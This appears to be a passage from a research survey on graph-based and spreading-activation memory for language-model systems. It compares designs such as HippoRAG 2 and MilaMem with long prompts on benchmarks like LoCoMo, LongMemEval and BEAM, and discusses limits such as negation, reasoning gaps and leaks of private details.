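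### Links that strengthen and fade

All these graphs can grow, but repeated evidence does not strengthen their links. Pattichis and Dovrolis (2026), in *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems*, propose giving each link two weights. The fast weight, the only one that retrieval uses, rises when a document mentions both concepts, and then decays. The slow weight has no direct input, but the two pull each other together:

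change in fast = −fast/2 + 0.2 × (slow − fast) + input

change in slow = −slow/10 + 0.2 × (fast − slow).

After a single shared mention, the fast weight falls from 1 to 0.30, 0.13 and 0.08 over the next three documents. Without a slow weight, it would be down to 0.03 by then. Repeated mentions build up the slow weight, which keeps the fast weight higher for longer. In a check on 13 Wikipedia articles about COVID-19, links that had appeared at least three times but not recently kept an average weight of 0.104, compared with 0.003 for a version with one weight. Only five pairs of concepts were in that group, and Pattichis and Dovrolis have not yet tested retrieval.

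The links in these memories don't specify how two things are related. A link between a drug and a disease can grow stronger as the two are mentioned together, but shared mentions alone can't establish whether the drug treats the disease or causes it.

Danig's proposal of November 2026, by contrast, keeps the relations. Each retrieved item can supply new cues for the search, and the language model receives a graph of evidence with named links such as cause, update and contradiction. For "Why was Project X canceled?", the graph might contain a lost account, a revised forecast, a smaller budget and the cancellation. The graph would give the model more structure than a ranked list. The case for the new cues is less clear, because ordinary spreading could also follow those links. Danig's worked example even starts from the lost account, which is what the person asking wants to find out.

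There are no measurements of the design yet. Danig says it would count against the design if a simpler method of ranking nodes in a graph recovered causes and sequences equally well on the same budget. Another proposed alternative is a set of notes that a language model periodically rewrites. According to Danig, Anthropic reported that adding such notes to search raised the score on an internal test from 53% to 61%.

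### When a long prompt or plain search is enough

Jiang and colleagues left HippoRAG out of their comparison because they considered it incompatible with a growing conversation. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, nevertheless ran its successor on LoCoMo. HippoRAG 2, which *From RAG to Memory* (2025) introduced, ties passages more closely into the graph and uses a language model during retrieval. Goel and colleagues compared it with a prompt containing as much of the recent history as would fit, and with MilaMem, their own system, which searches stored turns without a graph. These are the percentages of correct answers:

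| Memory | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | BEAM, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 6.8 | 15.6 |
| History in the prompt | 93.8 | 51.0 | 29.9 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 89.4 | 71.2 | 59.7 |
| MilaMem | 81.6 | 73.2 | 57.3 |

On LoCoMo, the benchmark behind SYNAPSE's main result, models do best when given the whole conversation rather than a selection from it. There were early signs of this in SYNAPSE's own tests, where the stronger GPT-4o scored 61.6 on single-fact questions with nearly the complete history and 46.5 with SYNAPSE. As models get better at reading long prompts, a 16,000-token conversation becomes too short to show whether a memory system is useful.

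The order reverses on longer histories. In the million-token conversations, the prompt held only about 122,000 tokens, so most of the history was missing. HippoRAG 2 answered twice as many questions correctly with about a tenth of the tokens. But MilaMem came close without a graph, and each score comes from a single run, so the result is stronger evidence for selective retrieval than for spreading activation. HippoRAG 2 was also much slower on LongMemEval, where it needed over 1,500 seconds per question, mostly to store the history as a graph, while the long prompt needed less than three.

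Other comparisons are similarly mixed. *Leto* (2026) reports that plain retrieval from the raw history beat its organised memory by 2.8 points on LoCoMo but lost by 6.8 on LongMemEval. It attributes the difference to organisation helping less when the question already identifies the information needed to answer it. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), plain vector search scored higher on LongMemEval than Mem0, a popular system that stores extracted facts. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) compared 12 memory systems with a long prompt and with plain vector search, and found that the best performer changed with the task.

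### Where the reasoning happens

These memories combine strengths from both traditions. They have separate, readable entries, as a symbolic network does, and a program can add new ones without disturbing the rest. They also match a question to nodes by learned similarity and give many candidates graded scores, as a neural network does. However, they don't automatically gain every expected advantage. HippoRAG 2 can delete a passage if given its exact text, but in 100 tests by Goel and colleagues, it never carried out a user's plain-language request to forget something.

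The links usually determine where activation can spread, not which facts imply which others. Glybovets and Makarov store the fact that Shevchenko wrote *Kobzar* as a directed relation, but let activation cross it both ways because a question may start from either end. The direction matters only in the text that the language model reads. If such a graph stored that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John, both facts would connect the same two nodes, and the language model would have to work out who loves whom.

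Retrieving the right evidence also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, HippoRAG's top five passages contained all the evidence needed for 75.7% of the questions, but only 46.6% of the final answers matched the reference exactly. Exact matching rejects some good answers, so the true gap is smaller. But to decide which of two people was born first, the model must still compare their birth dates, which the graph can at best supply. SA-RAG likewise prompts its model to reason through the retrieved text step by step and check any arithmetic.

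Activation also doesn't indicate whether a relevant fact is appropriate to mention. Goel and colleagues gave agents tasks in which some stored details were private. With HippoRAG 2, 94.8% of the answers were helpful, but 71.7% of the tasks involved a leak. Leaks were almost as common with the long prompt, so the graph was not the cause. With MilaMem, leaks fell from 57.6% of tasks to 31.8% when a language model checked each retrieved memory and held back sensitive ones that the task did not clearly require.

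The memory and the language model divide the work in the same way when a question contains "not". Activation still reaches Genghis Khan when the question excludes him, but in the new systems the language model that reads the retrieved nodes can reject him. If all 30 nodes concern Mongol warlords, the model has to rely on its own knowledge for a better answer.
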